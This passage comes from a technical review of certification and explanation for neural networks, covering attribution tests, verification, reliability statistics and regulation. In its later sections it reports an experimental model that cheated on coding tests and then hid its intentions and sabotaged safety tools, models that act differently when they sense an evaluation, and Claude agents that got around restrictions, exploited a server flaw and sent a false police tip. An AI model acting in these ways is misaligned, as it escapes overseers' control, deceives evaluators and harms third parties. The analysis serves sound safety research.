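Defenders of these methods have replied that the test is flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how the network's output changed. By this measure, Guided Backprop identified the important regions better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels. Several members of the group had helped invent LRP, but their mathematical objections don't depend on that.

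They prove that random noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two unrelated noisy pictures have almost no similarity. Plain gradients are noisy too, which may partly explain why they score well. They also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. For example, if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above cannot make it relevant. After they randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a network in which signals can skip layers, its scores for the 1,000 labels still resembled the originals.

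*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures with two objects and trained a separate network to name each object. The highlighting fell on the object the network was trained to name and differed clearly from a random network's highlighting, and Guided Backprop passed this version of the test.

These replies show that the randomisation test can't rank methods, but Binder and colleagues don't dispute that explanations should depend on the weights. Their point about the lower layers also doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's pictures stayed the same when the whole network was randomised. The blurring test has a weakness too, because it relies on how the network responds to partly blurred pictures, which may not have been in its training data. For an authority, a failure in either test is a reason to doubt an explanation, but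 a pass is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Hiding a bias from the examiner

A dishonest supplier could also design a network to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants a regulator to approve a biased classifier. The regulator can run the classifier and apply LIME or SHAP, but can't look inside it.

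Both methods rely on altered copies of an input, and these copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart and built a classifier of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f decides purely by race or sex, and ψ uses only unrelated features. Real people always get the biased decision from f, while LIME and SHAP mostly sample harmless decisions from ψ.

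They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. They report that the explanations of the disguised classifiers did not flag race or sex as important. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. A simpler defence for an authority that can read the code is to look for the detector, although a supplier might train a single network to behave in the same way.

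### What a score can predict

Honest suppliers can be misled as well. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's score shows what would happen if that feature changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a classifier reacts to the watermark on an X-ray.

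Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Linear means that if the network just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose that a user tries to tell from the score whether the network behaves in one way or another near the input. Then, for any flexible enough class of networks,

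specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the network has the behaviour in question, and specificity is the same chance when it doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, so the theorem means that no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof relies on the baseline, which usually lies far from the input. Changing the network elsewhere can give the score any desired value without affecting the network's behaviour near the input. In a small example of this effect, the toy network's y₂ rises from 76 at the baseline (0.5, 0) to 86.6 at the input (0.5, 0.9), so x₂ gets a score of 10.6. But y₂ peaks at x₂ = 0.5 and then declines, so raising x₂ above 0.9 would lower y₂.

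The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested each network on 20 examples. They found the right answers by varying one feature at a time and observing the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at detecting whether it mattered. LIME and plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

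The Shapley score of 10.6 correctly states how much of the rise from the baseline is due to x₂. But people use Shapley scores to predict changes, which is a different task. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For an authority, that amounts to testing a stated property or proving it with a verifier.

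### Explanations that a verifier can check

Some researchers have expressed explanations as properties that are either true or false. For example, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the network's label the same, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

In the toy network, x₁ = 0 is a minimal explanation of label 1 at (0, 1). With x₁ at 0, y₁ is 8x₂ and y₂ is 3x₂, so label 1 has the higher output for every x₂ except 0, where the two tie. Fixing x₂ = 1 instead isn't enough, because (0.2, 1) has label 2. Unlike a Shapley value, this explanation can't mislead anyone about how changing x₂ affects the label.

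To find such a set, a program starts with every feature fixed, frees some of them, and uses a verifier to check whether the label can now change. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) speed this up in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* by reusing information from the verifier's earlier checks. They tested the method on a traffic sign classifier, using 70 pictures for which the verifier had information to reuse. The explanations contained 844 features on average, far too many for a person to treat as a reason. Some may be larger than necessary, because the program has a time limit and keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier can't reach an answer. The definition is also very strict, since it lets the free pixels take any values, including ones that would turn the picture into something other than a traffic sign.

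Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's components do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others used it to shorten proofs of a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already allow almost 17 million inputs. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can reason about many inputs at once.

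A study of 102 ways to prove bounds on a network's accuracy found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. More faithful descriptions of the mechanism also gave better bounds. Proving a bound is a much stricter test of an explanation than a human rating, since a wrong account of the mechanism will usually lead to a weak bound. The main obstacle was the many small errors with no apparent pattern, because a short proof has to assume they all add up in the worst way. The network's task was also far simpler than recognising a pedestrian.

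*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies verifiers to circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour when the remaining components have fixed values, such as zero. Researchers normally check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other throughout a perturbation ball. Their program removes one component at a time and keeps each removal for which the proof succeeds.

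| Network | Components | Average circuit found by sampling | Average circuit with proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout the ball | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
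| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with a proof held throughout the ball, as the proofs guaranteed, and they were only slightly larger than the others. But the comparison favours the new method, because the sampling version checked each circuit on only three unaltered pictures. Checking random points in the ball as well would probably have caught many of the failures.

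The networks are tiny. The digit classifier has 10,479 weights and biases and apparently 34 neurons (the paper reports 31, but the layers it lists add up to 34). Verifiers can prove local robustness for networks with more than a million units, but here they have to run a new query for every component that might be removed.

Another limitation is that, in their experiments on classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compare only the output for the correct label. In the toy network, three of the six hidden units reproduce y₁ exactly for every input. They don't include the middle unit of the second hidden layer, which raises y₂ and causes the wrong label at (0.2, 0.8). A proof about y₁ would certify this three-unit circuit as a faithful account of the network, even though the circuit omits the cause of the mistake. Hadad and colleagues' general definition allows a comparison of all the outputs, which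 would avoid the problem.

Even a perfect circuit shows only which components matter. A person still has to work out what they compute, and a verifier can check that interpretation only if someone turns it into a precise claim.

### Does the law require an explanation?

Huang and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "mandates a 'right to explanation'". This reading of the law was disputed at the time. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and legal scholars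 disagreed about whether that included an explanation of an individual decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has since moved closer to the survey's position. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP and integrated gradients unreliable for this purpose, so a company that used Shapley values to explain the result this way could give her false information.

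Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including ones for hiring, credit and access to education, are used in a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask whoever uses the system to explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't cover the software that steers a car or an aircraft, so it gives no right to an explanation in the two industries on which the survey models its idea of trust.

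## Do the four methods together certify a system?

Verification, testing, attacks and explanations produce evidence about a network, but an authority approves a product, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians. Huang and colleagues list getting from this evidence to approval among their future challenges. They ask how such evidence could support a claim that a system will work correctly for the next 100 days with a probability above 99%.

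Suppose a manufacturer proves a pedestrian detector locally robust at all 10,000 pictures in a test set. The proofs cover only those pictures and small perturbations of them. They don't show how often a car will encounter other pictures, or what the car will do after a wrong label, which could have no effect or cause a crash.

The uncovered part can be almost all of the input space. In the toy network, the ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 1) covers 1% of the input square. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, a ball of that radius covers at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of all possible pictures, or about 1 part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Real digits occupy only a tiny part of that space, so balls around test pictures may cover a much larger share of the inputs a product receives in practice. That share is very hard to measure.

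### The assurance case

Engineers usually connect evidence to a claim about a product with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) outlines an assurance case for a neural network. The main survey cites this paper as a start on the missing step, and Xiaowei Huang and James Sharp worked on both.

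An assurance case begins with a top claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For a pedestrian detector, the smaller claims might be:

- The detector's failure rate is below a stated limit, as shown by proofs and tests.
- The tests match the roads and weather in which the car will drive, as shown by records of both.
- The rest of the car copes with the remaining failures, as shown by trials of the whole vehicle.

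Writing the argument down makes a weak step easier to find but does not strengthen it. Zhao and colleagues develop only the part about reliability and leave robustness and interpretability as goals for others to work out.

Their measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, where each new input counts as a demand:

failure probability = sum over all inputs x of wrong(x) × Op(x)

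Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network mislabels x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability that the next input the network receives in use will be x. Local robustness involves neither quantity.

### How many tests does a failure rate take?

The simplest way to support a claim about the failure rate is to run the network on new, correctly labelled inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use. Suppose that the claim is a rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. The tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

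(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 tests. If the engineers retrain the network to fix that failure, they have a different network and must start again with new tests.

This is a weak claim for a car, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a wrong label about every 17 minutes. If every wrong label counted as a failure, the survey's goal of a 99% chance of 100 days without failure would require a rate near 1 in 10 billion, and about 26 billion failure-free tests to support it. Some aviation limits are stricter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

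The tests also have to be independent. The same camera takes 29,956 pictures in 50 minutes, but they might all show one road in one kind of weather. If every hundred consecutive pictures count as only one independent test, the whole drive amounts to about 300 tests and supports a failure rate of only about 1 in 100. Zhao and colleagues write that dependence between demands is believed to matter little when failures are rare, but they call for more study. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this dependence with a model in which a test's result can depend on the previous one.

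### Adding the proofs

Because testing alone needs so many inputs, Zhao and colleagues use Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with some confidence from earlier work, including verification, and updates it with results from using the system. In their conservative version, the assessor states only part of their initial belief, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". The calculation then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

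Verification can supply such a statement. If every input inside the verified balls gets the right label, failures can happen only outside them, so the failure probability is at most ε, the share of inputs in use that fall outside. (Zhao and colleagues call ε a "lower bound" in their text, but it is an upper bound, as in their formula.) The assessor also needs a confidence level θ for this reasoning, since the verifier may have a bug or a person might label some inputs in a ball differently.

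After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most a target p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ], provided that ε is no larger than p

In the least favourable case, the failure probability is either ε or just above p, and nothing in between. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proves a similar two-value result for autonomous vehicles. With p at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives the following:

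| Confidence before testing (θ) | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 8,300 |
| 50% | About 32,700 |
| 10% | About 57,100 |

Strong evidence from before the tests can therefore make most of the tests unnecessary. With weak evidence, the Bayesian calculation requires more than 29,956 tests, because it gives the probability that this network is good, whereas the simple calculation limits the chance that a bad network passes.

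The condition on ε is the main obstacle. If the balls leave out more than 1 in 10,000 of the inputs in use, the guaranteed confidence is zero however many tests the network passes, because the assessor's statement is then consistent with a failure probability just above the target. In the toy network, the one verified ball would leave ε at 99% if all inputs were equally likely, but at 1 in 20,000 if 99.995% of the inputs in use fell in that ball. In the second case, the same proof would be very valuable.

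Image classifiers fall far short of this. At the usual perturbation distance, the best certified networks for small colour photographs are provably right on only about 42% of test pictures, and the next picture a product receives may lie outside every verified ball. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a later model that combines the operational profile with evidence from robustness verification. The paper also breaks down safety targets for a whole system into requirements for its parts.

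The other methods in the survey have no comparable formula. Zhao and colleagues work out an example only for verification, and say that quantifying the link between other development activities and the failure rate is an open challenge. An assessor who learns that a test suite reached 98% neuron coverage, or that the engineers used adversarial training, has to guess how much more confidence to place in the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring how often explanations agree with a person's own, but this has the same weakness as the survey's human ratings.

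Operational records also need to be detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers software that has failed twice. If nobody recorded what kinds of failure they were, a cautious assessor has to calculate the confidence for each possible combination of kinds and use the lowest.

### When the conditions change

Every figure above depends on the operational profile. Suppose that a network mislabels 1 in 100,000 pictures of dry roads and 1 in 100 pictures of rainy ones, and that the manufacturer tests it only on dry roads. It has a 74% chance of passing all 29,956 tests, and the claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000 is true for dry roads. If the car then drives where 20% of pictures show rain, the rate becomes

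0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

This is 1 in 500, or 20 times the claimed limit. Rain in just 1% of the pictures would make the claim false. The network hasn't changed, and every test result is still correct.

A proof of local robustness remains true under distribution shift, but the share of inputs inside the verified balls can fall, which raises ε. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for any argument from past use.

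A manufacturer can look for such a change by labelling new pictures from the road, but only after the car has been driving in the rain. If the system fails on 1 in 500 pictures, a sample of about 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### From the network to the rest of the system

A car may avoid an accident after a wrong label, because it has a second sensor or corrects itself on the next picture, and it may still crash after a right one. Uber's test car detected the woman it hit in Tempe well before impact, but its designers had left emergency braking to the operator.

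It is hard to calculate how much a backup improves reliability. Suppose a camera network and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian about 1 time in 10,000. But if both miss everyone in heavy rain, and 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is out in heavy rain, the car misses at least 1 in 1,000. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues say, it is an open challenge to work out how reliable each part must be for the whole system to meet its target.

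Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, describes a more practical approach in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). He reports that engineers used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing network for avoiding collisions. They found that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

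Cofer also describes a demonstration that resembles the Simplex architecture. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a way to avoid another aircraft, and a monitor switches to the backup if necessary. The engineers also tried this with a deliberately defective network. An assurance case for such a system can rest partly on the monitor and the backup.

### What official bodies have accepted

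The clearest official use of these methods concerns a much less critical component. In April 2023, EASA and Collins published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), whose test case was a ground maintenance network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The project used formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

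EASA accepted that formal methods can help to assess a model against some key objectives in its guidance. It recommended no particular tool and said the tools needed further development to cope with larger models. EASA's summary doesn't report that it approved the estimator for use. Cofer presents the result more favourably, saying it established formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance", but his company had a stake in the result.

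One property in the project was monotonicity, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. An engineer might require that the estimated bearing life never goes up when a sign of wear increases. Such a property comes from knowledge of bearings, so a proof of it is more informative than a proof that the answer stays the same near one example. The estimator is also a benchmark in VNN-COMP, where Ladner and colleagues list three versions of the network and three properties for 2026.

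EASA's larger project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, studied three harder cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection for maintenance. Its findings feed into EASA's rulemaking on AI. According to the *MLEAP Final Report*, researchers must still find "efficient and practicable means of compliance" for several areas of EASA's guidance.

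Standards bodies have written down how to use the methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the 24029 series, covers formal methods. Under the standard, developers define the set of inputs on which the network should work and the property to check, then use a verifier to look for a proof or a counterexample. The standard includes stability (close to local robustness), reachability, and the relative importance of each input. It states that a guarantee of local robustness doesn't extend to other samples in the dataset.

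A draft third part under the same title (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods. Developers would have to measure robustness under changes they expect, such as different lighting, and under combinations of them, then repeat the assessment regularly with new data while the system is in use. The draft also describes the approach behind CLEVER, but recommends it only for comparing networks, not as an absolute measure. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC list it as still under development.

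The draft requires a threshold before each assessment but lets the developer choose the number. Levy and Perl find the same gap in regulation, where no major framework states an acceptable risk as a number. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical tool called RoMA then be used to check the network against them.

RoMA makes random small changes to an input and, for each change, records the highest score given to any wrong label. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often a score would exceed a set limit. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the small ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of exact values and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

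Levy and Perl overstate the result when they call it an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. gRoMA uses only inputs that the network already labels correctly, so its figure leaves out ordinary mistakes. The estimate for rare failures also depends on the far end of a fitted curve, where there are few samples or none. gRoMA limits the error of its average with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample's average can be from the true average. To keep that error below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 150 million inputs. The proposal to make authorities choose a number is still good, and doesn't depend on gRoMA.

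### Do the methods cover each other's weaknesses?

The case for combining the four methods is that each can do something the others can't. A verifier covers every input in a small region, while tests can reach inputs outside it. Attacks can expose a false proof, and certified training produces networks that verifiers can check. An explanation may reveal that a network relies on the pavement in its images, which might prompt engineers to collect different test images.

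But most of these combinations strengthen the same narrow claim, that the label stays the same near a known input. Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on no pictures of wheelchair users and labels all wheelchair users "no pedestrian". A verifier could prove that this label never changes within a ball around such a picture, so attacks within that ball would fail. Tests could reach full coverage without including a wheelchair user, and an explanation that highlights the chair might look reasonable. A correctly labelled picture of a wheelchair user would reveal the fault, but the survey's testing chapter is mostly about coverage, with little on sampling the conditions of use.

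Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define certification as provable guarantees on individual decisions, so they don't address whether the four methods together certify a system. They say these guarantees can form part of a wider safety process with regulation and clear accountability, but "considerable scientific and methodological progress is needed" before developers adopt the tools. Certification is still limited to models with few inputs, they say, and existing tools treat a network as a single block, while safety-critical systems need methods that can analyse parts and combine the results. Marta Kwiatkowska helped to develop one of the first verification methods for neural networks, so she has no obvious reason to understate what such methods can do.

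She and Zhang also describe a kind of verification that comes closer to giving a failure rate. It proves that a property holds on at least a given share of a region. In their two-input example, the method proves the property for 94.3% of the region, although it holds everywhere in the region. The share is measured by volume, so it equals a share of real use only if every input is equally likely.

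The four methods together are most convincing for small networks with a few physical inputs. Cofer argues that the aircraft industry could begin with these, even for the most critical functions, if engineers can show that the networks have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense tests. He suggests that ordinary testing against requirements might be enough for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. He doesn't expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the objectives for critical functions yet.

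## What do the surveys leave out, and has later work supplied it?

Huang and colleagues knew that their four properties were only part of what makes a network safe. Their chapter on future challenges covers much of the rest, including a language for writing specifications, distribution shift, monitoring during use, reinforcement learning, and systems with several components. It has almost nothing on the danger that a network will be trained towards the wrong objective, learn a goal that fails in new conditions, behave differently when tested, or do exactly what a malicious user asks.

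Researchers have since made progress on most of the problems in that chapter, using tools much like those in the survey. For the other four dangers, developers rely mainly on evaluations and on limiting what a model can do, because few of the requirements are precise enough to prove that a model meets them.

### The problems the survey postponed

Each verification method in the survey handles a few properties, written in its own way. Huang and colleagues wanted a common language, comparable to linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to state requirements for programs that run over time. In LTL, for example,

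G (request → F granted)

means that at every moment (G), if there is a request, the program will eventually (F) grant it.

Neural network researchers now have languages of this kind. The one used in VNN-COMP describes conditions on inputs and outputs. Vehicle, by Matthew Daggitt and others, lets an engineer write a property in terms of physical quantities such as speed. It then translates the property for a verifier, a training algorithm or a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs).

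Engineers who have a specification language must still decide what to specify. Huang and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested deriving specifications from how training examples are distributed across the possible inputs. That would not have helped the pedestrian detector trained without wheelchair users, because a specification derived from its training data would omit them too.

On distribution shift, Huang and colleagues were most concerned about inputs that are far from all the training data but that the network still labels with high confidence. They proposed monitoring the network during use. In one method they cite, Chih-Hong Cheng and others record the activation patterns that the training inputs for each label produce. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern that wasn't recorded for the label the network gives it.

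Suppose that the toy network's training data consisted of (0, 1) with label 1 and (1, 0) with label 2, and that the monitor watches the second hidden layer:

| Input | Label from the network | Pattern | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | On, off, on | No |
| (1, 0) | 2 | On, on, off | No |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2 | On, on, on | Yes |
| (0.106, 0.894) | 1 | On, on, on | Yes |

If label 1 is correct for both of the new inputs, the monitor catches the mistake at (0.2, 0.8) but raises a false alarm at (0.106, 0.894). The user can set the monitor to also accept patterns that differ from a listed one in a single unit. This removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the mistake.

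Later monitors are more sophisticated, but they face the same trade-off. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and others proved that in several settings no algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably without further assumptions, so a monitor that detects snow and fog may still miss other kinds of change.

Huang and colleagues note that their methods for reinforcement learning can analyse a single decision, but that rewards may depend on many steps, or infinitely many. Verifiers for closed-loop systems have improved since then, and ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for verifying machines with changing physical states, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. The networks in this category are mostly small, and their inputs are measurements such as position and speed.

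The survey proposes assume-guarantee reasoning for whole systems. Engineers might prove that a car is safe if its detector misses at most a certain share of pedestrians, and then show separately that the detector meets this limit. The reliability models and backup controllers described earlier follow this approach, but showing that the detector meets the limit is still the hard part.

### Two lists of problems from alignment research

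*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, was already well known when the survey appeared. It describes five ways a learning system could cause accidents, with a cleaning robot as the main example. Huang and colleagues cite it when discussing distribution shift, to support the idea of identifying inputs on which a network should not be confident.

| Problem | Example | Closest topic in the main survey |
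|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | None |
| Reward hacking | The robot covers a mess instead of cleaning it up | A remark about mismatched objectives |
| Scalable oversight | The robot can't ask a person about every object it might throw away | Distance as a substitute for human judgement |
| Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | None |
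| Distribution shift | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Future challenges |

Reward hacking shows most clearly how these problems differ from the survey's four properties. Suppose a robot loses one point for every mess it can see. It scores −2 if it cleans up eight of ten messes, but 0 if it covers its camera, so training favours covering the camera. A verifier could correctly prove that this behaviour is robust, meaning that the robot covers its camera under every small change in the lighting.

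The four properties are about the function that training produced. Amodei and his co-authors ask whether the designers trained it towards the goal they intended. The survey comes closest to this question in its discussion of distance measures, where Huang and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's view that people want explanations when the formal objective of training doesn't match the real consequences of using the system. They take this as a reason to look for distance measures closer to human perception, and don't consider other ways an objective could be wrong.

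*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, overlaps more with the survey. Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Under robustness, it covers adversarial examples, but calls for research that goes beyond small, imperceptible changes and prepares for rare, extreme events. Monitoring includes detecting unusual inputs, which the survey also discusses, and finding hidden functions that an attacker has planted in a network, which is related to the survey's short section on data poisoning. The survey has no counterpart to alignment, which covers objectives that are hard to specify and easy to game, or to systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to improve cyber defence and institutional decisions.

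### The case for leaving these problems out

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the networks in the survey only label pictures. A pedestrian detector takes no actions, so it can't knock over a vase, and it doesn't learn by trial and error on the road. Labels are a workable standard because people can usually tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian, and engineers can collect better labels if the existing ones are poor. Today's language model agents also did not exist when the first version of the survey appeared in 2018.

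This is a good defence of the choice of properties, but a weaker one of the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", which Huang and colleagues present as covering systems in general. Objectives can also be wrong in perception tasks. Suppose one detector misses five pedestrians in 1,000 pictures and makes no other mistakes, while another misses one pedestrian and raises 20 false alarms. An objective that counts every mistake equally ranks the first higher, with 5 mistakes against 21, although many car makers would prefer the second. The survey's targeted version of robustness can give some mistakes more weight than others, but only for small changes around a known input.

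The defence is weakest for networks that choose actions. Lauro Langosco and others showed why in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided obstacles and ran to the far right, often passing the coin. The training reward had been correct, but it couldn't distinguish between "get the coin" and "go right". A test for unfamiliar inputs might detect the moved coin, but making the network more robust would only make it better at running past the coin.

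Reward hacking is now also a practical problem. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model could cheat, for example, by ending the test program early with the code that signals success. After learning to cheat, it also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented these other behaviours, which suggests that they arose from what it had learned about its own role. Measuring the model's robustness to small changes would not have revealed this.

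### Networks that notice a test

A language model agent can behave differently in a test than in use, without any change to its weights, because the test contains many clues that inputs in use lack, such as invented names or an unusually easy chance to misbehave. Software testers normally assume that a program behaves the same way in both. This holds for a classifier in the sense that the same picture always produces the same output, rounding aside. The disguised classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP also behaved differently when examined, but a person had designed them to do so.

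*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, although a model that detected the test might be expected to behave better than usual.

The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered that rate. This is evidence of misunderstanding more than of deception. Either way, the test result doesn't carry over directly to real use.

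Interpretability methods can help detect such effects, a use the survey didn't foresee. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released by Anthropic in November 2026, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's report gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. An authority would need this information to correct the test results.

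The survey's idea of an attack also excludes misuse. It covers an attacker who changes an input so that the network gives a wrong answer, but not a person who asks a language model for help with a cyberattack. That person wants a right answer, and the safe response is to refuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 researchers, discussed such dangers ten months before the survey's first version, though few of the networks in the survey could have given such help.

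### Why no perturbation ball describes the requirement

A series of incidents in 2026 shows what a specification for an agent would have to cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
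- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police page about an unsolved homicide, it used the form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model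 sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

Local robustness has almost no bearing on this. A page of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 100 million variants that differ in one token. Suppose a verifier proved that the model does the same thing on all of them. If the model submits a false tip on the original page, it would also submit one on every variant. The proof would also not cover the pages that matter most, such as a hospital's form or a tax office's, because they share few words with the police page.

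Other surveys use a more general form of property, with a condition on the input and a condition on the output. One could try to write the requirement that way:

for every history h and action a, if a would get around a restriction in h, then the model doesn't choose a

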